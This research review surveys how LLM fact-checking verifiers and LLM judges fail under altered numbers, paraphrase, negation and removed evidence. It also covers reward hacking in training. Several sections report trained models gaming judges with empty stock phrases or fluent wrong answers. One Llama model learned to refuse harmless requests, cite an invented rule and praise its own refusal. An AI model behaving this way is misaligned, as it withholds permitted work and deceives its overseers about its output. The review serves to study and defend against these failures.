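Changing one number can make a true claim false. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took 260 true and 604 false claims, each with its evidence, from QuanTemp, a collection of numerical claims from fact-checking organisations. They altered the numbers in six ways.

Aarnes and Setty made three of the alterations in two versions, one that kept a true claim true and one that made it false. They spelled numbers out in words, either unchanged or 10% too high. They rounded numbers and added "about", but in the false version they first changed the value by 40 or 50%. They also replaced numbers with ranges, so that "25 percent" became "between 20 and 30 percent" in the true version and "between 30 and 40 percent" in the false one.

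The other three alterations replaced a number with a random one of the same length, put a minus sign in front of a percentage, or hid the digits behind # signs. True claims altered in any of these ways were always relabelled false. False claims kept their label under every alteration, because a claim can be false for several reasons and correcting a number may not make it true.

These are results for true claims, in per cent, with no examples in the prompt:

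| Model | Unchanged claim accepted | Correct range accepted | Wrong range rejected | 10% too high rejected | Random number rejected | Minus sign rejected | Hidden number rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.3 | 70.2 | 82.4 | 68.5 | 91.1 | 62.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4 | 62.2 | 80.3 | 58.8 | 84.5 | 43.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 86.0 | 78.2 | 87.6 | 78.2 | 87.9 | 34.0 | 12.4 |
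| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4 | 79.8 | 75.0 | 56.8 | 78.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 73.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 89.2 | 33.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7 | 43.9 | 93.1 | 83.6 | 96.7 | 54.9 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 71.5 | 61.7 | 90.4 | 82.6 | 89.7 | 58.8 | 16.9 |

Aarnes and Setty measure robustness by comparing how often a model rejects altered claims with how often it accepts unchanged ones. This can make a model that rejects claims too readily look robust. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking rejected wrong ranges more often than any of the other 10 models and modes, but it also rejected more than half of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy on ranges was 68.5%, the lowest of the 11, compared with 82.7% for GPT-5.

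Thinking raised balanced accuracy on claims with ranges by 8 to 12 points in the three models that Aarnes and Setty ran with and without it (Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1). This fits the view that written reasoning helps when a check takes several steps, since the verifier has to find the figure in the evidence and compare it with both ends of the range.

All 11 models were better at rejecting rounded numbers with errors of 40 or 50% than those with errors of 10%. Writing the correct number in words barely changed how often most models accepted a true claim, so the number words were not the problem. In one case, a model treated the difference between $330,000 and $300,000 as minor. That may be reasonable for a remark in a debate but not for a company's accounts, so a verifier's instructions should specify how much error to tolerate.

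The labels behind the poor results in the last two columns are doubtful. A claim with a hidden number is undecided, not false, but the models could only answer true or false. Many filled in the number from the evidence and accepted the claim. The models also often treated the minus sign as a typo, which is natural in a sentence like "unemployment fell to -4%". Only 51 claims had a minus sign, so each one changes the score by about 2 points.

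### Examples in the prompt and longer reasoning

Adding two ordinary examples to the prompt, one true claim and one false, made some models more lenient. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 85.6% of correct ranges, up from 70.2%, but rejected 58.0% of wrong ones, down from 82.4%.

Aarnes and Setty then gave Qwen and Gemini an example of each alteration, labeled "false". The models rejected many more altered claims. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B rejected 68% of claims with hidden numbers, up from 16%. Much of what Aarnes and Setty call a recovery came from the models rejecting claims more readily, including correct ones. With thinking on, the share of wrong ranges Qwen rejected rose from 87.6% to 94.6%, but the share of correct ranges it accepted fell from 78.2% to 66.9%, so its balanced accuracy on ranges fell by 2 points. Adding similar correct claims labeled "true" to the examples might have prevented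 this.

The thinking models produced longer reasoning on claims they misjudged. Gemini averaged 877 reasoning tokens on those claims and 635 on the others, while Qwen averaged 876 on those it misjudged and 397 on the others. Aarnes and Setty attribute this to overthinking, but the misjudged claims may have been harder, as Rao and colleagues warned about their own verifier.

One of Aarnes and Setty's examples of overthinking also has a questionable label. The claim is that young people took up more than 1 million of more than 2 million work opportunities. According to the evidence, they took up 1.1 million of 2.5 million. Aarnes and Setty say the model should have rejected the claim outright, but both parts of it are literally true.

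### Paraphrase, typos and accidental changes of meaning

Liu and colleagues sort attacks on fact-checking by what the attacker changes (the claim, the evidence, or both) and by the size of the edit, from single characters to whole articles. Some attacks disrupt the search for evidence, before the verifier is used. When researchers reworded FEVER claims in a conversational style, the share of relevant documents that one search tool found fell from 90% to 72%.

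Ordinary paraphrasing does little to reduce the accuracy of a verifier that already has the evidence. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters check scientific claims against a table or figure. A language model had rewritten each claim to fix its grammar, improve its flow, match a conference's style, impress reviewers or sound more cautious. Most models showed no significant drop in accuracy. The clearest exceptions came from the rewrites meant to impress reviewers, which lowered the F1 score of Qwen3-VL-32B from 0.805 to 0.771.

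The weakest model, InternVL3-2B, gave supported claims an average probability of 0.84 and refuted claims 0.81. It was hardly using the evidence, so its stability meant little.

Cautious wording raised the probability of "supported" in all 11 models, by 0.02 to 0.06 for supported claims and by 0.02 to 0.09 for refuted ones. Adding a single hedging word, such as "approximately", had a smaller effect in the same direction. Part of this shift is justified, since "approximately 46.6%" is true of more figures than "46.6%" is. Human annotators judged that about 18% of the rewrites they checked had changed the meaning. Hedging could still cause a verifier with a fixed threshold to accept a borderline false claim.

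Typos and scrambled text cause larger drops, at least in older and smaller models. *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) applied 16 kinds of edit to FEVER claims and tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on them. Without examples in the prompt, Gemma 7B scored 77.4% on the original claims, 74.3% with synonyms and 74.7% with numbers written as words. It scored 65.0% with the words out of order and 50.9% when look-alike digits and symbols replaced half of the letters. Asking Mistral 7B to think step by step raised its score on the original claims from 72.7% to 81.1%, but lowered it on jumbled ones from 60.3% to 58.1%.

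Comparisons between edits are more reliable here than comparisons with the original claims. Mamta and Cocarascu trained BERT, an older model, for the task, and its score fell from 94.0% to between 81.4% and 81.8% after each of four unrelated edits: contractions, expanded contractions, number words and synonyms. Most short claims contain no contraction to expand, so much of the fall probably came from something common to all the edited sets, perhaps their spacing or the selection of claims.

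Some edits also changed the correct verdict by accident. In one published example, swapping characters turned 1997 into 1979, but the label remained "supported". Llama and Gemma answered "refuted", which was correct for the new text but was counted as a failure.

When an attacker rewrites a false claim to get it past a verifier, the rewrite must still make the same false claim. *AtomEval* (Cen, 2026) measured how often rewrites by language models fail to do this. For the false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* dates from 2010, Mistral 7B produced a rewrite that gave the true year, 2007, so a verifier that accepted the corrected date would not have been fooled. Human annotators found 217 of 420 sampled rewrites invalid for this or similar reasons.

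Cen then filtered out invalid rewrites automatically by breaking claims into their component facts. In one style of attack on a verifier based on Llama-3-8B, this lowered Mistral's success rate from 55.8% to 33.5% and GPT-4's from 8.2% to 6.3%. The filter makes mistakes, but raw success rates still overstate how often rewriting fools a verifier.

### Negation

Adding "not" to a claim should reverse the verdict if the evidence supports or refutes the claim. Otherwise, the verdict should be "not enough information" for both versions. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a failure in an older model, Llama-2-70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

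Current models still have trouble with negation in question answering. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) inserted a negation into questions that eight models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated the original answer in 37 to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Some models may have taken such an odd question for a typo, much as verifiers did with the minus signs.

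Models repeated their original answer more often when they were confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced the computation inside four open models and found that negation weakens the original answer and strengthens some favoured alternative, such as "Paris". The model still gives the original answer if support for it is strong enough. A verifier could similarly accept the negation of a well-known fact because the original is familiar. However, Yoon and colleagues did not test claim-checking, and a verifier given evidence can use that as well as its memory.

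The wording of a test can also distort its result. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that a model may answer "yes" to a question beginning "Is it not correct that" because of the phrasing. The paper gives "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" as a neutral pair. A test for claim verifiers could ask both questions about the same claim and evidence and give credit only when both answers are right, so a verifier that always answered "yes" would score zero.

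## Responses that win acceptance without being correct

Most of the altered claims and solutions described so far don't change in response to the verifier's decisions. When a verifier supplies the reward for training another model, its inputs are harder to judge because they do change. Training reinforces the answers that the verifier accepts, so over thousands of answers it becomes a search for anything the verifier will accept, whether or not it is correct.

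### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) came across the problem when one of their training runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the 7B model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When they gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, it replied to 94% of them with only the same stock opening phrase, and the judge accepted about 90% of its replies.

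The judge's task should have been easy. It saw the question, the reply and a reference answer, and only had to decide whether the reply's final answer matched the reference. To see how common the failure was, Zhao and colleagues tried ten replies with no content on 12 judges. Some were only a space or a punctuation mark, and others were stock openings in several languages. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is false. These are the average false-acceptance rates for seven of the judges, in per cent:

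| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 |

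The first two test sets cover general knowledge and open questions, and the other three cover mathematics, with AIME the hardest. Claude 4 accepts almost none of the empty replies on the multi-subject set but more than a quarter of them on MATH and AIME, so a low rate on one set doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

Accuracy on normal answers did not reveal this weakness either. Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, which consists of such answers, close to o1's 95.7%. The averages also understate the risk in training, where a model needs only one reply that the verifier wrongly accepts. On AIME, General-Verifier, a model built for verification, accepted the ten replies 14.7% of the time on average but accepted one of them 87% of the time.

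### Size, prompted reasoning and the missing question

Zhao and colleagues ran the same test on Qwen2.5 judges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The false-acceptance rate was lowest at 0.5B, but that judge's verdicts hardly agreed with human ones. The rate rose sharply at 1.5B and 3B, dropped at 7B and 14B, and climbed again at 32B and 72B. The 7B and 14B judges had the best balance of accuracy and resistance to false acceptance.

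Their tentative explanation for the largest judges is that these models solve the question themselves, compare their own answer with the reference, and pass the reply because those two match. They had seen Claude 4 do this occasionally. If they are right, hiding the question should help, and asking the judge to reason might make things worse. They tried both. In the reasoning condition, the judge wrote out its comparison five times and the majority verdict counted. The false-acceptance rates, in per cent:

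| Test set | 72B, standard | 72B, no question | 72B, reasoning and voting | 7B, standard | 7B, no question | 7B, reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 34.6 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 34.5 | 15.2 | 2.3 | 23.9 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 12.8 | 0.7 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 81.0 | 22.1 | 6.1 | 51.6 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

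The mathematics results fit the explanation well. Without the question, the 72B judge accepted almost nothing. Reasoning hurt the judges most on GSM8K, whose problems both can solve, and a prompt to think step by step may have led them to do so. But on NaturalReasoning the 72B judge still accepted half of the empty replies when it had no question to solve, so those acceptances must have another cause.

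A judge that can't see the question may also reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. Zhao and colleagues measured only false acceptances with the shortened prompt, not these false rejections. They recommend the shortened prompt for mathematics and advise caution elsewhere.

Reasoning is not always harmful, either. It lowered Llama-3-8B's rate on MATH from 85.6% to 42.5%. Reasoning and voting changed together, so their separate effects are unknown, though voting can't remove an error that recurs in every sample. o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, averaged 6.0% over the five sets, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o.

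### How far the repair reaches

To fix the flaw, Zhao and colleagues started from an existing set of 160,000 training items for judges, each with a question, a reference answer, a reply and a verdict. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer, which is usually a statement of what the solution will do. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, added them to the original items, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set.

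The repaired judge accepted the ten empty replies 0.1% of the time on average, although none of them appeared in its training data. It scored 94.5% on VerifyBench, so it was not simply rejecting everything.

Most of the improvement, however, came from the original items. Another Qwen2.5-7B judge, trained only on those 160,000 items, averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. Adding the truncated answers helped mainly on NaturalReasoning, where it cut the rate from 5.2% to 0.7%.

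The repairs gave hardly any extra protection against new inputs. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested the repaired judge and its unrepaired counterpart on a large collection of short replies that had fooled other models. They counted a question as failed if any reply in the collection succeeded, so the rates are higher than they would be for a typical single reply. The repaired judge failed on 2 to 10% of questions, and the unrepaired one on 2 to 11%. Neither judge accepted a wrong solution when the researchers added the same text to the end of it.

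Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues didn't use their repaired judge to train a model. Li and colleagues did train models with their own judge, based on Qwen3-30B. Before they hardened it, false acceptances caused 5 of 10 training runs to collapse on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K, but none collapsed afterwards. A new search still found replies that the hardened judges accepted in 9 to 31% of cases, but the training runs apparently never produced them.

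### Which flaw a model finds first

A model can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes writes the reply in question and the verifier accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction. If the model writes $N$ answers per training step and a share $p$ of them are of a given kind, the expected number of false rewards for that kind is

$$E = N \times p \times \text{FAR}.$$

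They call $E$ the exposure. With 256 answers per step, a reply that the model writes once in 1,000 answers and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns an average of 0.23 rewards per step. A reply that the model writes once in 100 answers and the judge accepts 30% of the time earns 0.77, so the model should learn the second reply first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

They tested this by training a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Without intervention, the model wrote only 19 empty replies among 174,760 answers, and 300 steps of training did not lead it to exploit any flaw. They therefore fine-tuned the model on examples of 14 kinds of empty reply. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model then learned to exploit one of them. The exploited kind had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-acceptance rate in only 6.

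A verifier that was more accurate on ordinary answers could still be easier to exploit. One verifier had 97.9% accuracy on these answers, compared with 93.3% for the model its developers built it from. On hard problems, the verifier was exploited in all three runs and the original model in only one, because the verifier accepted more of the empty replies.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem, and if the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight, every accepted answer is reinforced with weight

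$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The weight is about 0.7 when the judge accepts five of the eight answers and about 2.5 when it accepts only one. On a hard problem, that one may well be the empty answer.

Lyu and colleagues planted the replies, so their runs show which flaw a model finds first but little about how often a model finds one unaided. Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed without planted replies, but it used a larger model and a much more lenient judge.

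Lyu and colleagues also checked two open judges released in 2026, both with thinking switched off. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 replies on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one reply, a single symbol, on 84.7% of problems and each of the others on at most 3.2%. Newer models can evidently still have this flaw, and averaging acceptance rates over many replies could hide it. The study used only judges that fit on one GPU beside the training run, so it excluded the largest models of late 2026.

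Occasional checks by a trusted grader may not make up for a flawed verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. During training, the model's share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Preventing this drop required a perfect grader on every second training step, and even then the model kept using the word.

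### Fluent answers that are wrong

A simple filter could catch replies with no content. It would not catch an answer that reads well and ends in the wrong number, which is what training tends to produce when the judge has no reference answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K problems against such judges, and ran a control in which the reward came from the true answers. The results on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 steps, in per cent:

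| Model in training | Source of the reward | Accepted by the judge | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B judge | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| 0.5B | 3B judge | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| 0.5B | 7B judge | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |
| 0.5B | true answers | – | 33 → 32 |
| 1.5B | 1.5B judge | 78 → 99 | 61 → 43 |
| 1.5B | 3B judge | 69 → 90 | 61 → 59 |
| 1.5B | 7B judge | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |
| 1.5B | true answers | – | 61 → 65 |

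In one accepted answer, the model correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge gave it a score of 0.82.

In the control, the 0.5B model learned nothing measurable even from true answers, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge doesn't count against that judge. Its fall to 9% under the 1.5B judge does count against the 1.5B judge. The 1.5B model gained 5.4 points from true answers on a larger test but made no clear gain under any judge. Larger Qwen judges were harder to fool, but by the end of training the 7B judge was passing about half of the wrong answers. All the judges gave verdicts without writing out their reasoning, and one that wrote out the addition might have caught the sum of 31.

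### Scoring the steps

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, should be harder to fool because a wrong answer requires a wrong step somewhere. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested two families of these models. Skywork's models estimate the chance that the solution will succeed, and the estimate after the last step is the solution's overall score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for errors, and the lowest step score is the overall score. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

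Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, changed the average score by 0.04 at most. Scores fell further when the numbers in the question no longer matched those in the solution, by 0.85 on average for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 but Skywork's by only 0.15. Some of those solutions may have been sound apart from the inserted sentence, which would partly justify Skywork's small drop. The paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about which model did better on solutions paired with the wrong question.

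Using the model's internals to search for text that raises scores exposed larger weaknesses. The text found for the smallest Skywork model raised its average score for flawed solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The method barely changed the 7B Skywork model's scores and failed on Qwen, though each test involved only eight solutions.

Qwen was still easy to exploit in ordinary training. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on AIME problems with the step scores as its only reward. When Qwen supplied the scores, the model's reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and its accuracy fell to zero, because it had learned to write one sentence announcing a solution and stop. A reward based on the lowest step score encourages this, because a response that makes no claims has no errors to lower its score.

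Under the small Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. The low accuracy alone proves little. AIME problems are far too hard for a 1.5B model, and the experiment lacked a control with true answers like Wang's. A second test is more informative. On new problems, the trained model's solutions scored 0.641, compared with 0.246 before training. After the researchers reworded them, leaving the mathematics alone, they scored 0.472. Style therefore accounted for

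$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = 43\%$$

of the gain. The same kind of rewording had hardly affected Skywork's scores for ordinary solutions. Model size may explain some of the contrast, since the earlier test used the 7B version, but training had also steered the solutions towards whatever style the scorer favours. A robustness test on ordinary solutions can't detect that.

### Judges that reason

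Thinking made a small judge less sensitive to planted cues such as padding, but those cues did not adapt to the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied what happens when answers do adapt. Their tasks were open-ended requests with no single right answer, so they treated the scores of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct. They trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce these scores, which ran from 0 to 9, either directly or after written reasoning. They then used the judges' scores as the reward for training three other models, and gpt-oss-120b scored the trained models' answers.

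Models trained with judges that gave direct scores earned nearly full marks from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually collapsed. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7B to 14B, and a larger judge only delayed the collapse. With reasoning judges of 4B and 8B, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then steeply.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to counter this trick, but none of the rewrites worked.

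The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, the small Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers scored 86.2% on those prompts. The other two trained models did not do as well on this benchmark.

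Liu and colleagues also varied how the judges learned and how much they reasoned. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set (100 is perfect) was a poor guide to what happened in training:

| Judge | Agreement | Later scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, direct, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | fell |
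| 8B, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | fell |
| 8B, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | mixed |
| 8B, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | rose |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | rose |

More reasoning helped only judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The 8B judge trained by trial and error to reason agreed with gpt-oss-120b as often as the 4B judge did, but models learned to fool it much as they fooled the direct judges. A 1.7B judge with long reasoning was also fooled, though less badly than the direct 1.7B judge.

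Models trained with reasoning judges received higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. But gpt-oss-120b gave its highest scores to answers that refused the request, so its scores can't show that the answers improved. A judge that closely imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also make the same mistakes, in which case a model that learns to fool the judge will also fool gpt-oss-120b. Human ratings of answers from different stages of training would show whether the answers improved during the slow early rise in scores.

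## Removing the evidence behind a claim

Some of the judges in those training runs accepted replies that contained no answer. Researchers can test fact-checking verifiers for a related mistake. They take a claim, such as "Queen is a British rock band formed in London", and delete the sentence that settles it from the document. The verdict should then change to "not enough information". If the verifier still answers "supported", it may have found other evidence in the document, or it may be relying on what it learned in training.

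Atanasova and colleagues (2022) ran an earlier form of this test in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*. They cut information from the evidence while keeping the text fluent, then compared which evidence models and people labelled sufficient. Training with the shortened texts as contrasting examples made models better at detecting missing information and at checking the claims themselves.

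### Deleting what the verifier cites

Deng and colleagues remove the sentences that the verifier itself cites, so their test also shows whether a verdict depends on the reasons given for it. The verifier reads a claim and a numbered list of sentences, then returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences that justify it. The researchers delete those sentences, ask about the same claim again, delete whatever the verifier cites next, and continue for four rounds.

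The full text supports or refutes every claim in the test. If $a_r$ is the share of claims that get this original label after $r$ rounds of removal, immediate sensitivity is

$$\text{IS} = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}.$$

GPT-4o-mini gave the right label to 87.2% of FEVER claims when it had the full text. After the first removal it still gave that label to 39.3%, so

$$\text{IS} = 1 - \frac{39.3}{87.2} = 0.549.$$

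A verifier that always abstained once its evidence was gone would score 100%. The results for four models on FEVER, in per cent, with the middle column worked out from the other two:

| Verifier | Right label, full text | Same label after first removal | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 46.7 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 39.3 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2 | 27.5 | 67.0 |
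| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20.1 | 75.2 |

When the models kept their verdicts, they sometimes cited a sentence unrelated to the claim, no sentence, or a number that wasn't on the list.

A verdict that survives can still be justified, because the first round removes only the sentences the verifier cited. All four models cited 70% or less of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, and the rest stayed in the text and could still settle the claim. FEVER's annotators also marked enough sentences to justify each label, but not every sentence that could. A verifier that cites sparingly therefore looks less grounded than one that cites everything relevant. Later rounds remove more of the remaining evidence. By the fourth, Gemini had dropped 98% of its correct verdicts but Llama only 68%, so remaining evidence explains Gemini's earlier surviving verdicts better than Llama's.

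The formula also counts any loss of the original label as sensitivity, including a switch from "supported" to "refuted", which missing evidence can't justify. This flaw matters little because such switches occurred in at most 1% of cases on FEVER and at most 2.98% on any of the four datasets that Deng and colleagues used.

They attribute the surviving verdicts to parametric knowledge. As they removed evidence, Llama's internal state just before its answer moved towards its state when given only the claim and told to use general knowledge. This fits their explanation, but some of the movement would happen anyway, because a text with fewer sentences is more like no text. Claims about invented bands and companies would be a cleaner test, because no model could have learned the answers in training.

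### Training on texts with the evidence removed

Fine-tuning Llama on FEVER in the ordinary way raised its label accuracy from 83.1% to 96.2% and cut its immediate sensitivity from 43.8% to 10.8%. Deng and colleagues then trained another copy on pairs. It saw each claim once with the full text and the right label, and once without the evidence sentences, where the right answer was "not enough information". They first had three other models look for evidence that the annotators had missed, so that they could delete this too. Both copies trained only on FEVER. In per cent:

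| Test set | Ordinary: label accuracy | Ordinary: sensitivity | Paired: label accuracy | Paired: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.2 | 10.8 | 95.7 | 99.1 |
| SciFact | 90.0 | 9.8 | 89.4 | 92.2 |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.5 | 3.9 | 74.9 | 95.6 |
| Check-COVID | 87.9 | 9.2 | 88.9 | 92.6 |

The ordinary copy's low sensitivity may come from the labels it was trained on rather than from a greater reliance on memory. Deng and colleagues left out all claims originally labelled "not enough information", so this copy was apparently never trained on that label as a correct answer. A model trained to choose between two labels will probably choose one of them whatever is missing from the text. Training a third copy on FEVER's own "not enough information" claims would show how much of the gap in sensitivity comes from having seen that label.

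The same omission inflates the ordinary copy's accuracy, because a verifier that never abstains isn't penalized for it when every test claim has a definite answer. This may partly explain why the paired copy scores almost 10 points lower on Climate-FEVER, where the evidence consists of single sentences from several articles and can look incomplete. If the paired copy lost those points mostly by abstaining, some of its abstentions may have been reasonable.

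Even so, the conclusion that better grounding did not reduce accuracy holds only in comparison with the untrained model, which scored 69.4% on Climate-FEVER. Deng and colleagues also trained a copy with the additional evidence labels but without any texts that had evidence removed. It beat the paired copy on all four datasets, by 9.9 points on Climate-FEVER and by 0.4 to 2.2 points on the others.

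The paired copy also took a test much like its training, since in both cases someone had deleted the sentences that settle the claim. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* gives a reason to worry about this. Its researchers trained DeBERTa, a small classifier, on scientific claims, varying only how they built the "not enough information" examples. They then tested it on 54 examples in which, according to human annotators, the evidence was related to the claim but did not settle it. The share that the classifier recognised as undecided depended on its training examples:

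| Evidence in the "not enough information" training examples | Recognised as undecided |
|---|---|
| An empty placeholder | 0% |
| An unrelated passage | 22% |
| Other text from a cited document | 68% |
| A passage that shares many words with the claim | 69% |

The classifier trained on placeholders scored perfectly on new placeholders. It had learned to detect missing text, which is much easier than detecting an incomplete argument. Before any fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters handled related passages well, but fine-tuning on placeholders alone made it fail in the same way in all five runs.

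Deng and colleagues' training pairs resemble the two harder kinds of example, because they remove the evidence and keep the rest of the document. That may be why the training carried over to the other three datasets. But Deng and colleagues always deleted all the known evidence, so their results don't show what the verifier does when a claim needs three facts and the text contains only two of them.

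### When part of the evidence is missing

Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGROUND*, tested this case with 1,625 true claims that each need several pieces of evidence. One claim, that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer, follows from three statements: the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth, a hemisphere of the earth is a place, and a place has the most sunlight in summer. Given only the first statement, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3 Sonnet answered that the claim followed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that it did not, and so did an entailment classifier, a smaller model trained specifically to decide whether one text implies another.

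The language models were prompted to judge "based solely on" the evidence. These are the results on two of the four datasets, in per cent. EntailmentBank consists of science facts like the one above, and WiCE of claims from Wikipedia.

| Verifier | EntailmentBank: complete evidence accepted | EntailmentBank: incomplete rejected | WiCE: complete evidence accepted | WiCE: incomplete rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
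| Entailment classifier | 87.1 | 79.4 | 54.7 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.9 | 18.8 | 87.4 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 34.4 | 68.4 | 85.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 67.9 | 44.2 | 97.2 |

The classifier is so strict that it rejected almost half of the WiCE claims that had complete evidence. Its balanced accuracy on EntailmentBank is 83.3%, compared with 65.9% for GPT-4o, and it also leads on two datasets of multi-step questions. On WiCE, GPT-4o is slightly ahead, with 76.9% compared with 75.4%.

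Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models fill gaps in the evidence from memory. On EntailmentBank, however, some of the missing facts are obvious. A reader may reasonably accept the hemisphere claim without being told that a hemisphere is a place, just as a judge may reasonably pass a word problem that omits an obvious multiplication. All the claims are also true, so a model that recalls the missing fact and one that is merely lenient would both accept them. A matching set of false claims with equally incomplete evidence would distinguish the two, because a model that remembered the facts would have reason to reject the claims.

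Asking GPT-4o for written reasoning made it better at rejecting incomplete evidence but worse at accepting complete evidence. When it had to check relevance, completeness and redundancy before answering, it rejected 62.9% of the incomplete evidence sets on EntailmentBank, up from 34.4%, and accepted 88.2% of the complete ones, down from 97.4%. The gain outweighed the loss there, but on WiCE the same prompt raised accuracy on incomplete evidence by 11.5 points and lowered it on complete evidence by 18.6.

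### Abstaining when the evidence is there

A verifier that abstains too readily does well on tests where evidence is missing but serves users poorly in ordinary work. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) followed 293 claims through a complete fact-checking system to see whether errors came from the search, the verifier's reading of the evidence, or the rules that checked its verdict afterwards. The verifier was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model.

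The first test made searching easy by using small collections of passages built from the annotators' evidence. The system still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The verifier had the complete evidence for 33 of these claims. It abstained on 15 of them, and a rule changed its verdict on the other 18.

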